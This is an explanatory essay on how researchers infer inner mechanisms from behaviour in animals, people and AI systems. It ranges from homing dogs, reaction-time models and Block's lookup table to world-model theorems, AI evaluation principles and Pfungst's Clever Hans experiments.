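# Inferring how a mind works from what it does: animals, people and AI systems

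## What it means to infer a mechanism from behaviour

Comparative psychology is the study of behaviour and cognition across species. Researchers in its present-day cognitive branch, often called comparative cognition, want to know both whether animals can do something and how they do it. Animals cannot describe their own thinking, so researchers mostly infer the inner process from what an animal does, in the wild or in an experiment. People who study artificial intelligence (AI) increasingly reason about AI systems in the same way. Such inferences are difficult because very different inner processes can produce the same behaviour.

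A dog that runs off into a forest after a deer may come home by a route it has never taken. Benediktová, Adámková and colleagues (2020), in *Magnetic alignment enhances homing efficiency of hunting dogs*, put GPS collars on hunting dogs in Czech forests and found new routes in about a third of the returns. A new route makes it very unlikely that the dog was just following its own scent trail back, but several other explanations remain. The dog might have smelled its owner on the wind or recognised a clearing. It might have used path integration, which means keeping track of the direction and distance home by adding up its own movements. Or it might have a cognitive map, a stored representation of where places lie relative to one another that also works for routes never travelled. A magnetic compass could be helping with either of the last two.

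A mechanism is the inner procedure that turns what a subject senses and remembers into what it does. Many different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, which is known as the many-to-one problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition* treats this as a case of underdetermination, where the available evidence fails to settle what to believe about a hypothesis. Every science has such cases, but they are especially common in the study of minds, because minds are complex and hard to observe. The entry cites the psychologists Michael Tomasello and Josep Call, who conclude that fieldwork shows what animals do, and so what needs explaining, but that finding the underlying skill takes experiments.

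### Three levels, and four ways to differ

David Marr, a British neuroscientist who studied vision, argued in his book *Vision* (1982) that a full account of any information-processing system has to explain three things: what the system computes and why, what representation and procedure it uses, and what hardware it runs on. His example was a cash register, which computes addition. It can add decimal digits from right to left and carry, or it can work in binary, and it can do either with gears or with transistors.

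The same division applies to the dog. Suppose it runs 300 metres north and then 400 metres east. It has to compute the way back, which is 500 metres roughly south-west. One procedure keeps two running totals, metres north and metres east, and reverses both at the end. Another stores a single distance and bearing and updates both after every stride. A third finds the dog's position and the owner's on a cognitive map and takes the difference. All three give the same answer on this trip, though the map only helps a dog that already knows the area. A mechanism belongs to Marr's middle level. Behaviour gives the most direct evidence about the top level and dissection about the bottom one, so researchers most often have to infer the middle one.

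Procedure is also only one of the ways in which two intelligences can differ, and the others are easy to mistake for it.

- They can take in different information. A large language model (LLM), a neural network that learns to predict text and usually then gets further training to answer questions and carry out tasks, receives text in chunks called tokens. A common number such as 100 may reach it as one symbol, where a person sees three digits.
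- They can follow different procedures on the same information, like the two dogs that keep their running totals in different forms.
- They can differ in capacity. An infant who does not search for a toy under a cloth may believe that the toy is gone, or may have too little short-term memory to keep looking for it.
- They can have different goals. Benediktová and colleagues left out 16 excursions from which the dog never came back. Such a dog may have been lost, or it may have been more interested in the deer.

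Whether two minds behave alike does not establish whether they use the same procedure. The philosopher Tobias Starzak and the evolutionary biologist Russell Gray make a similar point about causal understanding, in work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. They would ask what kinds of causal information an animal can pick up, how it combines them, and how flexibly it uses the result, rather than simply whether it has causal understanding.

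### How much a result is worth

There is a simple rule for how far a result should move anyone between two hypotheses about a mechanism:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how much more probable hypothesis A is than hypothesis B before the test, and the posterior odds are the same comparison afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result if A is true, divided by its probability if B is true. In symbols, for a result E:

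P(A|E) / P(B|E) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(E|A) / P(E|B)]

This follows from dividing Bayes's theorem for A by Bayes's theorem for B, since the overall probability of the result appears in both and cancels.

Suppose hypotheses A and B start at even odds, and an animal passes a test that it would pass with probability 0.9 under A and 0.8 under B. The odds move to 0.9/0.8, or 1.125 to 1 in favour of A. If A and B are the only candidates, the probability of A has risen from 50% to about 53%. If the animal would instead pass with probability 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B, a pass would move even odds to 9 to 1, or 90%. Reaching 90% with the weaker test would take 19 independent passes, and repeats of one test on one animal are rarely independent, since whatever shortcut worked the first time will probably work again. Failing the weaker test is stronger evidence than passing it, because the probability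 of failure is 0.1 under A and 0.2 under B, so a failure halves the odds on A.

The prior matters too. Someone who started with odds of 1 to 20 for A would have odds of 9 to 20 after the animal passed the stronger test, a probability of only 31%. So two people can agree on how strongly an experiment supports A and still disagree about how likely A is. Morgan's Canon, the advice to prefer "lower" mental faculties when explanations fit the evidence equally well, makes most sense as a claim about these prior odds.

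The rule compares only the hypotheses that somebody has thought of, and in practice numbers like 0.8 are judgement calls. It also helps little when one side can adjust its hypothesis after seeing the result. Starzak and Gray complain that researchers can construct an associative account of any outcome once they know it. (Associative learning strengthens or weakens links between events, or between actions and their results.) A hypothesis tailored to a result predicts that result perfectly, so the likelihood ratio barely counts against it. It should therefore get a lower prior, but people seldom agree on how much lower.

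A success test records only whether the subject solves the problem, and most success tests resemble the weaker of the two above. Checking whether the dog comes home is a success test, and nearly every hypothesis about its navigation predicts that it will. Checking whether it takes a new route is more informative, because a dog following a trail would hardly ever take one. But a new route does very little to distinguish path integration, in which the dog adds up its own movements, from smelling the owner. The owner could help distinguish them by walking quietly to another spot while the dog is away. A dog using path integration should then return to the original spot, while one following the owner's scent should go to the new one.

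Daniel Cristol and colleagues ran a test of this type on crows in 1997. Crows drop nuts on roads, and people had wondered whether the birds use cars as nutcrackers. If so, they should drop more nuts when a car is coming. Cars should make no difference if the birds just evolved to drop nuts from a height. The crows were no more likely to drop a nut when a car was coming. Alex Taylor and colleagues want comparative researchers to go further and test for signatures, meaning patterns of errors, limits or biases that some candidate mechanisms predict and others do not.

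### From anecdotes to cognitive science

Researchers were slow to recognise the need for such tests. George Romanes, a British naturalist, collected stories about clever animals in *Animal Intelligence* (1882) and concluded that almost every species was capable of intelligent thought. An anecdote is about the weakest kind of success test. If somebody saw a cat open a gate but nobody saw its earlier failures, we can't tell whether the cat understands the latch or stumbled on how to open it.

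Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, watched animals' early failures as well as their later successes. In experiments published in 1898, he shut cats in puzzle boxes and timed their escapes over many trials. A cat would try various actions, hit on the right one by accident, and get out faster as the trials went on. Thorndike concluded that animals learn by trial and error. According to his law of effect, actions with good consequences grow stronger and actions with bad ones grow weaker. Wolfgang Köhler, a German psychologist who gave chimpanzees spatial and tool-use problems, replied that trial and error could not explain everything they did, and that some of it took insight.

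The behaviourists, including John Watson and B. F. Skinner, stayed out of this argument and studied only the relations between the environment and behaviour. They worried about reading human qualities into animals, as people had recently done with Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to his questioners' faces. They avoided the many-to-one problem by not asking what mechanism produces the behaviour. Edward Tolman continued to ask, and argued in 1948 that rats in mazes form cognitive maps. Cognitive explanations became prominent again with the rise of cognitive science in the 1960s and 1970s. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, most researchers now accept that animals form representations, but they still disagree about how much these matter compared with association.

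### The same methods for AI systems

*Just aware enough* (2026) observes that evaluators of animals and of AI systems both have to rely mainly on behaviour. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* had already proposed sharing methods, urging AI researchers to learn from 120 years of argument about fair comparisons between species. Comparative psychologists had worked hard to avoid crediting animals with too much, and had more recently begun to worry about crediting them with too little. The paper described AI researchers as rightly sceptical of machines' scores, but said they hardly ever asked how the human results used for comparison were chosen and scored.

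More proposals followed as cognitive scientists began giving LLMs their classic experiments, a growing practice that *CogGym* (2026) describes. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, organise their advice around the same two errors. To avoid underestimating a system, they recommend varying the test conditions and tracing the cause of a failure. Early studies concluded that dogs cannot track hidden objects, because dogs did badly when an experimenter moved a reward out of sight inside a container. Later work showed that the container distracted them. Similarly, LLMs have had trouble adding large numbers, partly because of how tokens split the digits. Grouping the digits from right to left can greatly improve the answers. This is good evidence that the models have some ability to add, because regrouping digits should do little for a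 system that cannot.

Voudouris and colleagues recommend tests that control for specific alternative explanations, to avoid crediting a system with more ability than it has. Their example is image recognition. Neural networks have matched or beaten people at it, then failed on pictures with changes too small for a person to notice. The networks had mostly relied on superficial features such as texture.

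Melanie Mitchell (2025), in *On the Science of "Alien Intelligences"*, a lecture at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, made the case to AI researchers directly, adding the study of babies to the study of animals. Mitchell then set out the advice in an article for *AI Magazine*, *Six principles for evaluating cognitive capabilities in AI models* (2026). In *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, her own write-up of the lecture, the principles are roughly these:

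1. Be aware of your own tendency to see human qualities in the subject.
2. Be sceptical of hypotheses, including your own, and design control experiments for other strategies that could produce the behaviour.
3. Vary the test items, to see whether the ability is robust and whether it generalises.
4. Be curious about the mechanism behind a score.
5. Distinguish performance, which is what a subject shows in a given test, from competence, which is the capacity it has.
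6. Analyse the failures, and welcome negative results.

Mitchell thinks the second may be the most important, and she illustrates it mainly with studies of infants. In 2007 a team reported that infants prefer a puppet that helps another puppet up a hill to one that pushes it down. In 2012 a second group noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top in the helping scenes only. When they moved the bounce to the other scenes, the infants preferred the puppet that pushed the climber down, and when both scenes had a bounce, they split evenly. The original study's lead researcher replied in 2015 that the new scenes may have hidden what the climber was trying to do. In 2024 a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper. Mitchell complains that AI evaluation has very little of this back-and-forth.

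Her example of the fourth principle is a case of the many-to-one problem. Her group gave OpenAI's o3 and two other leading models of 2025 puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few example grids of coloured squares and applies it to a new grid. The group also asked for the rule in words. When people got the grid right, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with only about 70% for the models. In the remaining cases, the models got the grid right but gave a rule that was wrong, or one that fitted the examples without the intended concept, for instance by using the numbers that stood for the colours in their input. All of these answers count as correct in an accuracy score.

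It is less clear how far a model's stated rule reveals the procedure it used. Mitchell points out that the models' rules nearly always matched the grids they produced, even when both were wrong. But the rule and grid would also match if a model produced the grid in some other way and then made up a rule to fit it, so the match is probably not strong evidence that the model used the rule. Mitchell calls stated rules a first approximation.

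*Position: Principles of Animal Cognition to Improve LLM Evaluations* offers five principles that largely overlap with Mitchell's. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2026) summarises one of them as evaluating each system in ways that suit its own modalities and limitations. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) is stricter about what should count as a match with people. It reports that models built quite unlike human minds can still fit human behaviour very well, and it calls for tests of whether a model does so under human constraints, such as limited memory and learning as it goes. This stricter standard seems right for anyone who claims that a model works the way people do, but it matters less to someone who only wants to know how the model works.

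Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position: Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests*, object to giving AI systems tests designed for people and want new tests built for AI. Much of this is compatible with the comparative approach, since Voudouris and colleagues also warn that human tests fit other subjects badly. Deciding what the new tests should test is harder. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) points out that system instructions, tool access and added memory can all substantially change how an AI system comes across psychologically. Engineers can change any of these between tests, so a result may hold for one configuration of a model but not another.

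## What inputs and outputs alone cannot settle

More testing reduces uncertainty about a mechanism, but some would remain even if an experimenter could record every response a subject would ever give. In a 1956 paper, the American mathematician Edward Moore worked out which uncertainties testing can remove for simple machines. His sequential machines have a finite number of internal states. At each step the machine receives an input, moves to a state that depends only on its present state and that input, and gives an output that depends on its state. The experimenter can choose the inputs and read the outputs, but can't observe the internal states.

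Moore proved that no finite experiment can single out one machine, because some other machine would always have given the same results but behaved differently later. A lamp that switches between off and on at each press of a button could work normally for 1,000 presses and still contain a counter that keeps it off from the 1,001st press onwards.

Such a counter needs 1,001 internal states, though, and Moore also showed that knowing a limit on the number of states tells us how long a test might need to be. If two machines have at most n states each and behave differently, some sequence of at most 2n − 1 inputs will reveal the difference. To see why, suppose we pool the states of both machines, 2n in all, and group together those that no test so far tells apart. Allowing tests one input longer either splits a group or splits nothing, and once it splits nothing, longer tests won't split anything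 either. The states start in a single group, so at most 2n − 1 splits are possible before every state is on its own.

So with a known limit on the number of states, a finite test is enough. If n is 10 and there are two possible inputs, pressing and waiting, the experimenter has to try all 524,288 (2^19) sequences of 19 inputs. The machine also has to start from the same state each time. This is easy to arrange for a computer program but hard for an animal, because it will usually remember the last test.

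Even then, the experimenter has only found out how the box behaves. Here are two lamps that no such test can tell apart:

```
Two states:
A (off) --press--> B (on) --press--> back to A

Four states:
1 (off) --press--> 2 (on) --press--> 3 (off) --press--> 4 (on) --press--> back to 1
```

Waiting leaves both lamps as they are. The second lamp counts presses in fours, but no sequence of inputs can distinguish state 1 from state 3, or state 2 from state 4. The two lamps are behaviourally equivalent, meaning they give the same output to every possible sequence of inputs. Even complete data can identify only the class of equivalent machines. The experimenter can work out the smallest machine in the class, here the two-state lamp, but can't tell from the data whether it is the one in the box. The same thing happens in less artificial systems, such as neural networks that learn to add by different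 algorithms.

Whether two systems count as equivalent also depends on what the experimenter records. If the four-state lamp took slightly longer to respond to every fourth press, an experimenter with a stopwatch could tell it apart from the other lamp. Psychologists have timed responses for over a century for this reason.

### Serial and parallel processing

Psychologists have used response times to try to infer whether people process several items one after another (serial processing) or all at once (parallel processing). In 1966 Saul Sternberg studied how people search a short list of items held in memory. The time they took rose in a straight line with the number of items, and Sternberg concluded that they were checking the items one by one.

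Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, explains that this inference fails because a parallel search can also slow down as the list grows, since the answer has to wait for the slowest comparison. Suppose the comparisons run independently and each takes 1 second on average, with exponentially distributed times, which means that a comparison's chance of finishing in the next instant doesn't depend on how long it has been running. Then one item takes 1 second on average, two take 1.5, three take about 1.83 and four take about 2.08. Each extra item adds less time than the one before, so Sternberg's straight-line data did count against this kind of parallel search.

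Search times that rise in proportion to the number of items are also consistent with a parallel search with limited capacity. Suppose the comparisons share a fixed amount of processing power, and each one that finishes frees its share for the rest. If one comparison finishes every second on average, however many are running, then four items take 4 seconds on average and eight take 8, as in a serial search. In 1971 and 1972, Townsend showed that serial and parallel models can each reproduce the other's rise in times as items are added. Townsend in 1976 and Vorberg in 1977 published theorems proving that wide classes of the two models are equivalent.

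The two-item case shows how exact the imitation can be. Two items processed at once, each with an exponential time of mean 1 second, give a first finish after 0.5 seconds on average, because either of them can be the one to finish. The other item's remaining time still averages a full second, since an exponential process is never any nearer to finishing. The total averages 1.5 seconds. Now imagine a serial process that picks one of the items at random, spends an exponential time of mean 0.5 seconds on it, and then spends an exponential time of mean 1 second on the other. For both processes, the probability of having finished by time t is

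P(T ≤ t) = (1 − e^(−t))²

The whole distribution of times is the same, so more trials will not help. Recording when each item finished would not help either, because the order and timing of the two finishes also match.

Townsend points out that response times that stay flat as items are added can be strong evidence for parallel processing, whereas rising times mainly show that capacity is limited. He complains that many researchers knew this but kept calling rising lines serial for convenience, until people mistook the convention for a finding.

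Experimenters can do better by changing the difficulty of each item separately, for example by dimming one of them. They measure the mean time T for all four combinations of easy and hard and compute the interaction contrast:

T(hard, hard) − T(hard, easy) − T(easy, hard) + T(easy, easy)

This is the extra time that a hard second item costs when the first is hard, minus what it costs when the first is easy. With exponential times averaging 1 second for an easy item and 2 seconds for a hard one, the predictions in seconds are:

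| Process | Both easy | One hard | Both hard | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial, answer needs both items | 2.00 | 3.00 | 4.00 | 0 |
| Parallel, answer needs both items | 1.50 | 2.33 | 3.00 | −0.17 |
| Parallel, first to finish gives the answer | 0.50 | 0.67 | 1.00 | +0.17 |

In the serial process, the delays add up. In a parallel process that must finish both items, the delays partly overlap, so together they slow the response by less than the sum of their separate effects, and the contrast is negative. In a parallel process that can stop once either item is finished, delaying one item matters little as long as the other is quick, so delaying both slows the response by more than the sum of the separate effects.

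These signs do not depend on the exponential distribution. Let S₁(t) be the probability that item 1 is still unfinished at time t, and S₂(t) the same for item 2. If the first finish gives the answer, the subject is still working at time t only if both items are unfinished, which has probability S₁(t) × S₂(t) when the items are independent. The contrast of these probabilities across the four conditions is

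[S₁(t, hard) − S₁(t, easy)] × [S₂(t, hard) − S₂(t, easy)]

Both brackets are positive if a hard item is always more likely than an easy one to be unfinished. Adding up their product over time gives the contrast in mean times. If the answer needs both items, the same product appears with a minus sign.

The full distributions carry more information than the means. A serial process that stops after one item and one that goes through both have a mean contrast of zero, but the contrast develops differently over time. Gondan, in *Interaction contrasts for choice responses*, credits Townsend and Nozawa with showing in 1995 that the contrast has a distinct shape for each arrangement. Their approach became known as systems factorial technology.

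The approach can tell the serial and parallel processes apart only if we assume selective influence, meaning that changing one item's difficulty changes only that item's processing time. The serial imitation above can still match the parallel process if it violates this assumption. When item 1 becomes hard, the imitation's first stage must slow from an average of 0.5 seconds to 0.67, even on trials where it starts with item 2, which is as easy as before. This would be odd for a serial process, but not impossible. Zhang, Yang and Kujala (2018) warn that researchers usually cannot test selective influence, because they cannot observe how long each feature takes.

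The assumption seems reasonable when the items are simple and well separated, and it has made the method productive. *Studying visual search using systems factorial methodology* (Fifić, Townsend and Eidels, 2008) reports that experiments with small visual displays have repeatedly given decisive evidence for parallel processing. *Information-Processing Architectures in Multidimensional Classification* (Fific, Nosofsky and Townsend, 2008) tests the validity of the method itself, using tasks where people classify objects by several features. The candidate architectures for these tasks also include coactive processing, which pools the evidence from all the features into one total.

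Researchers can also test whether processing is serial or parallel by measuring accuracy instead of time. In one design that Townsend describes, people see five items together for 200 milliseconds, or each of the five alone for 200 milliseconds in turn. A serial process has only about 40 milliseconds per item when the five appear together, so accuracy should be lower in that condition, while a parallel process has the full 200 for each item in both. Two teams ran this comparison around 1970, and their results favoured parallel processing. But Townsend doubts that any one experiment can show which kind of processing people use in general. In other experiments, people seemed to process simple patterns in parallel and switch to serial processing when the patterns became complex.

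### Representation and process

Psychologists had a similar argument over mental images. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Imagery* separates the experience of picturing something from the picture-like representations that some theorists think underlie it. The best-known evidence for such representations came from Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler, who in 1971 asked people whether two drawings showed the same object from different angles. The time people took to answer increased almost linearly with the angle between the drawings, as if they were turning a picture in their heads at a steady speed. Other psychologists thought that the mind stores such objects as descriptions, more like sentences than pictures.

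Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour could not decide between them. A theory of this sort has to specify both a representation and the processes that work on it, and a change in one can make up for a change in the other. Suppose that a theory encodes what a person sees as an inner state (E), transforms that state (T), and reads off a response (R). Now let f be a function that translates every state into a different format without losing anything, so that f⁻¹ translates it back. A rival theory can encode with E and then translate. To transform a state, it translates back, applies T and translates again. To respond, it translates back and applies R. Reading from right to left, the rival computes

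(R f⁻¹)(f T f⁻¹)(f E) = R T E

Each translation cancels with its reverse, and the two theories predict the same responses to everything.

A dog that runs 300 metres north and 400 metres east could keep track of its position as two running totals or as a distance and a bearing, and the ordinary conversion turns either one into the other. If neither procedure makes errors, no set of journeys will distinguish them. Errors might, because a small mistake in the bearing throws off the dog's estimate of its position more the further it is from home, but the experimenter would then have to assume something about where the errors arise.

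Anderson's argument drew two main replies. Zenon Pylyshyn, a psychologist who was sceptical of pictures in the head, objected that producing the same responses is too low a standard. Two procedures can give the same answers but differ in how much work each problem takes, and so in how response times grow as problems get harder. A theorist can make the rival theory's times match too, by choosing how long each translated step lasts. But the theorist has then copied the pattern from the picture theory, and nothing in the rival theory explains why larger rotations should take longer.

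Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, accused Anderson of five fallacies, including the assumption that an invertible function connects the states of the competing theories. The algebra depends on this assumption, and f⁻¹ does not exist if one format leaves something out. A mental picture of a cup and a plate has to place them some distance apart, but nobody can recover that distance from the sentence "the cup is left of the plate". Someone who stored only the sentence should be unable to say later how far apart they were, so the two theories make different predictions in this case. Hayes-Roth also denied that a sentence-like theory deserves as much credence as a picture theory merely because it can account for the same data.

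The replies to Anderson seem to limit what a theorist may adjust after the fact to match a rival theory's predictions, much as selective influence limits imitations of serial models. Anderson is right that behaviour cannot decide between theories if theorists are free to choose any representation and any process. Few actual disputes are like that, since the theories usually specify what the representation leaves out and which operations are easy. Anderson himself thought that physiological evidence might settle the question where behaviour could not.

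### Block's lookup table

The philosopher Ned Block used an extreme case of the many-to-one problem to ask whether behaviour could ever be enough to show intelligence. In his 1981 article *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block defends what he calls psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. He argues against the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which.

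Block first revises the test, because human judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum found this in the 1960s with a simple program that imitated a psychiatrist. It looked for keywords such as "father" and returned stock replies, yet his secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. So Block drops the judge and requires the capacity to respond sensibly to any sequence of messages, a standard that Weizenbaum's program would fail within minutes.

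Block describes a machine that could pass an hour-long conversation test for intelligence. Its programmers write down every sensible conversation that could fit into an hour, an enormous but finite number. Whenever a message arrives, the machine looks up a stored conversation that begins with everything typed so far and sends the next line. Its replies are all sensible, but any intelligence in them belongs to the programmers. Block concludes that no pattern of behaviour is sufficient for intelligence.

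Block's view allows that intelligent beings could work differently from people. Suppose we met Martians who traded with us and wrote for our journals, but whose psychological mechanisms were very different from ours. They might draw inferences directly from sentences of ordinary language, while we first translate them into a logical notation. Block thinks it would be crude chauvinism to deny that the Martians are intelligent. His objection to the table is that it does no reasoning of any kind when it answers.

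*Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine's linguistic behaviour, rather than its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. This is hard to accept for the first hour of conversation, because Block stipulates that the machine answers as an intelligent person would. It is easier to accept for the second hour, when the table has run out but a person could carry on talking. The machine and the person were therefore never behaviourally equivalent in the full sense. Block can always make the table longer, but any finite table eventually runs out.

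A more practical objection is that nobody could build the machine. Suppose the judge types only "yes" or "no", 300 times. There are 2^300 possible sequences, about 2 × 10^90, and the table needs an entry for each of them to give its last reply. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, and real conversations allow far more than two options at each turn. This does not matter much for Block's purposes, because he is asking what intelligence is, and a machine that could never exist can still be a counterexample to a definition.

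A real brain or computer has limited storage, so a subject that copes with a very wide range of unforeseen inputs can't be looking up whole conversations in a stored table. It must exploit some regularity that lets it produce many answers from a much smaller store. The limit on storage doesn't show which regularity the subject uses, and it doesn't rule out small tables. If a test has 1,000 questions and the subject has met them all before, a table with 1,000 entries is enough to answer them.

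Limiting a device's size does not make Moore's finite test practical. A device with just 300 bits of memory, enough for about 37 characters of text, can be in 2^300 different states. By Moore's bound, the difference between two such devices might appear only after about 2^301 inputs. In practice, researchers have to rely on much narrower assumptions than a limit on memory.

### What a capable agent's choices reveal

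With strong enough assumptions, behaviour can reveal quite a lot about what a system contains. In 1970, Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem often summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) object that this "model" could be a rule that prescribes the same action in every state. They prove the more substantial result that an agent that is good enough at a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment, which an experimenter can extract from the agent's choices.

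Here, a world model means an estimate of the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probability P is the probability that taking action a in state s leads next to state s′. A world model gives an estimate P̂ of P for every combination of s, a and s′, with a limit on the error. Together, these estimates can be used to simulate the environment.

The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and that every state can be reached from every other. The probabilities of moving between states never change, and the agent sees the full state. The agent is deterministic and accepts goals as instructions. A simple goal is to reach some state now, at the next step or eventually. Goals can be chained into sequences or joined as alternatives, where achieving any one is enough. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.

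The agent does not have to be perfect. For every goal up to depth n, its probability of success has to be at least 1 − δ times the highest probability that any agent could achieve. So δ is a failure rate measured against the best possible agent, which may itself fail often if the task is hard. Given all this, the agent's choices determine an estimate with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

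For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.25 at depth 10, 0.075 at depth 100 and 0.024 at depth 1,000. So an agent that can achieve longer goals must contain a more accurate model, even if its failure rate is high, as long as that rate is below 1. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P is 0.001, the error at depth 100 can be nearly five times P, and an agent can do well without having learned that the event is possible.

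The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot can push a door that opens on 70% of pushes, and we want to learn this number from the robot without touching the door. We choose a number k and give the robot this goal: either raise your left arm first and then have the door open on at most k of your next 100 pushes, or raise your right arm first and then have the door open on more than k. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it can only pick the more likely alternative. It should raise its left arm if k is 90 and its right arm if k is 50. As we increase k, a perfect robot switches arms between 69 and 70, so we can estimate the probability at about 0.7 just by watching which arm it raises.

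An imperfect robot may switch in the wrong place, but only slightly. With δ = 0.1, it can choose the worse bet only if that bet is at least nine-tenths as likely to succeed as the better one, so the chances must be closer than about 47% to 53%. Longer series of pushes make the estimate more precise, because the proportion of openings varies less from series to series. Each push adds two sub-goals to the depth, getting to the door and getting the required result, so the accuracy of the model depends on the depth of the goals.

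Richens and colleagues also show that an agent needs no such model if it only cares about the immediate result of its next action. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices put no limit on the error of P̂. So the theorem depends on long sequences of sub-goals, and success on any number of one-step tasks can't replace them.

The assumption that the agent does fairly well at every goal up to depth n is demanding. However, the proof uses only a small set of these goals, and an experiment suggests that the method can tolerate worse agents. Richens and colleagues generated a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, and trained agents on random paths through it. At every depth tested, the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply. But the agents did well on average, and a simplified version of the method still recovered the probabilities with a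 low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. This is encouraging, though the environment was very small.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the other assumptions. The agent may choose at random, as long as δ is below one half, and it may see only part of the environment's state. A random agent might raise either arm, so the experimenter has to find out which it raises more often. The result also covers less general agents, which only have to handle goals with two alternatives.

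The method would be hard to apply to animals because no one can explain the bet about the door to them. It is much better suited to AI systems that follow instructions, but the experimenter still needs to know that the system is competent and is pursuing the goal it was given. If the system has the right model but plans badly, the method may not reveal what it knows. If its goals are unknown, the experimenter has to infer them from behaviour too, and even a preference for simple explanations cannot solve that problem.

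The theorem is about the true probabilities, which a competent agent has to respect. Richens and colleagues note that if we assume instead that the agent acts almost optimally given its own beliefs, the same method recovers the probabilities it believes, whether or not they are correct. That version would suit psychologists better, but it assumes that the agent has a world model, which is often the point in dispute.

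Neither version shows how the agent stores the model. As Richens and colleagues say, the theorem establishes that the information is in the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, but leaves open whether the agent uses it to plan. The robot might simulate 100 pushes before it raises an arm. It might store the number 0.7 and compare it with k/100, or have a separate habit for each value of k. It might also use a table like Block's, with an action for every goal and history, and we could work out the same probability from the entries. All of these robots choose the same arm every time, so the method returns the same model for each. Similarly, a dog could choose its routes well enough to reveal the layout of a forest without having a cognitive map.

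## Controls that reveal which cue the subject uses

Before working out a full mechanism, researchers usually try to find out which information the subject is responding to. They list the cues that could produce success and run a control condition for each, which is a version of the test that removes or alters that cue and leaves the rest unchanged. They then check whether the subject still succeeds.

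Either result can mislead. A homing dog that still finds its owner when the wind carries the owner's scent away from it may have followed the scent on other days and used another cue this time. A dog that gets lost while wearing a blindfold may have been navigating by sight, or the blindfold itself may have bothered it. Experimenters can check whether the disturbance caused the failure by adding a comparison with the same disturbance but the cue left in place, such as a blindfold that the dog can see through.

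### Clever Hans

In 1904 Hans, a horse in Berlin, seemed able to do arithmetic, read, use a calendar and name musical notes. He gave most of his answers by tapping a forefoot. Many people suspected his owner, a former mathematics teacher named von Osten, of giving him secret signals, but Hans also answered strangers while von Osten was away.

That September, thirteen men, including the psychologist Carl Stumpf and a circus manager, met to look for deliberate signals and found none. They also thought that unintentional signals of the familiar kinds were absent, and they recommended further research. Many people wrongly took this to mean that a commission had declared Hans able to think.

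*Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911) describes the experiments that Pfungst then ran with his colleague Stumpf. He first kept the questioner from knowing the answer. In one test he showed Hans a number on a card that no person present could see, and compared the results with trials in which the questioner had seen the card. If Hans was reading the card, the questioner's knowledge should have made no difference.

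| Task | Correct when the questioner knew the answer | Correct when the questioner did not |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a number | 98% of 42 | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a named word among several cards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |
| Counting balls | 8 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

For the addition test, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans could have known the sum. Pfungst alternated the two kinds of trial, so Hans was unlikely to have been tired or upset in only one of them. The wrong answers were often far off. For example, Hans tapped 14 times when the card showed an 8.

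Hans gave the correct day of the week for 4 of 14 dates that the questioner had not worked out. His keeper, who was standing nearby, turned out to know those four answers. After that, Pfungst insisted that nobody present should know the answer.

Hans evidently needed something from a person who knew the answer, so Pfungst next used large blinders to test whether Hans had to see that person. Hans was right in 6% of the 35 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. He wore the blinders in both sets of trials, so discomfort does not explain the difference. An earlier pair had been too small, and in 39 of the 108 trials with that pair, nobody could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. He got 72% of those 39 right. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which would put Hans's success rate without sight at about 50% and suggest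 that he did not need to see the questioner.

The cue was a movement of the questioner's head. After asking a question, people leaned forward slightly to watch the horse's foot, and Hans began to tap. When he reached the number they were waiting for, they relaxed, their heads jerked up a little, and he stopped. Pfungst could still get correct answers with his back to the horse, which contradicts the many retellings in which Hans reads faces.

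Pfungst confirmed this by making the movements on purpose. When he lowered his head slightly, Hans started tapping in 29 of 30 trials. When he asked for 13 but stayed bent over until he had counted 20, Hans tapped 20. The blinders had shown that Hans needed to see the questioner, and these trials showed that head movements were enough to control his tapping, whatever the question was. Shouting had occasionally seemed to interrupt Hans, but it no longer did once Pfungst learned to shout without moving.

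To find out why the trick worked for strangers, Pfungst played the horse's role himself. He asked 25 people to concentrate on a number while he tapped with his hand and watched them. All but two made the same kind of head movement when he reached their number, and hardly any of them noticed doing so. He attached levers to four people's heads and measured an average jerk of about a millimetre. He estimated that von Osten's jerks were at most a fifth of a millimetre.

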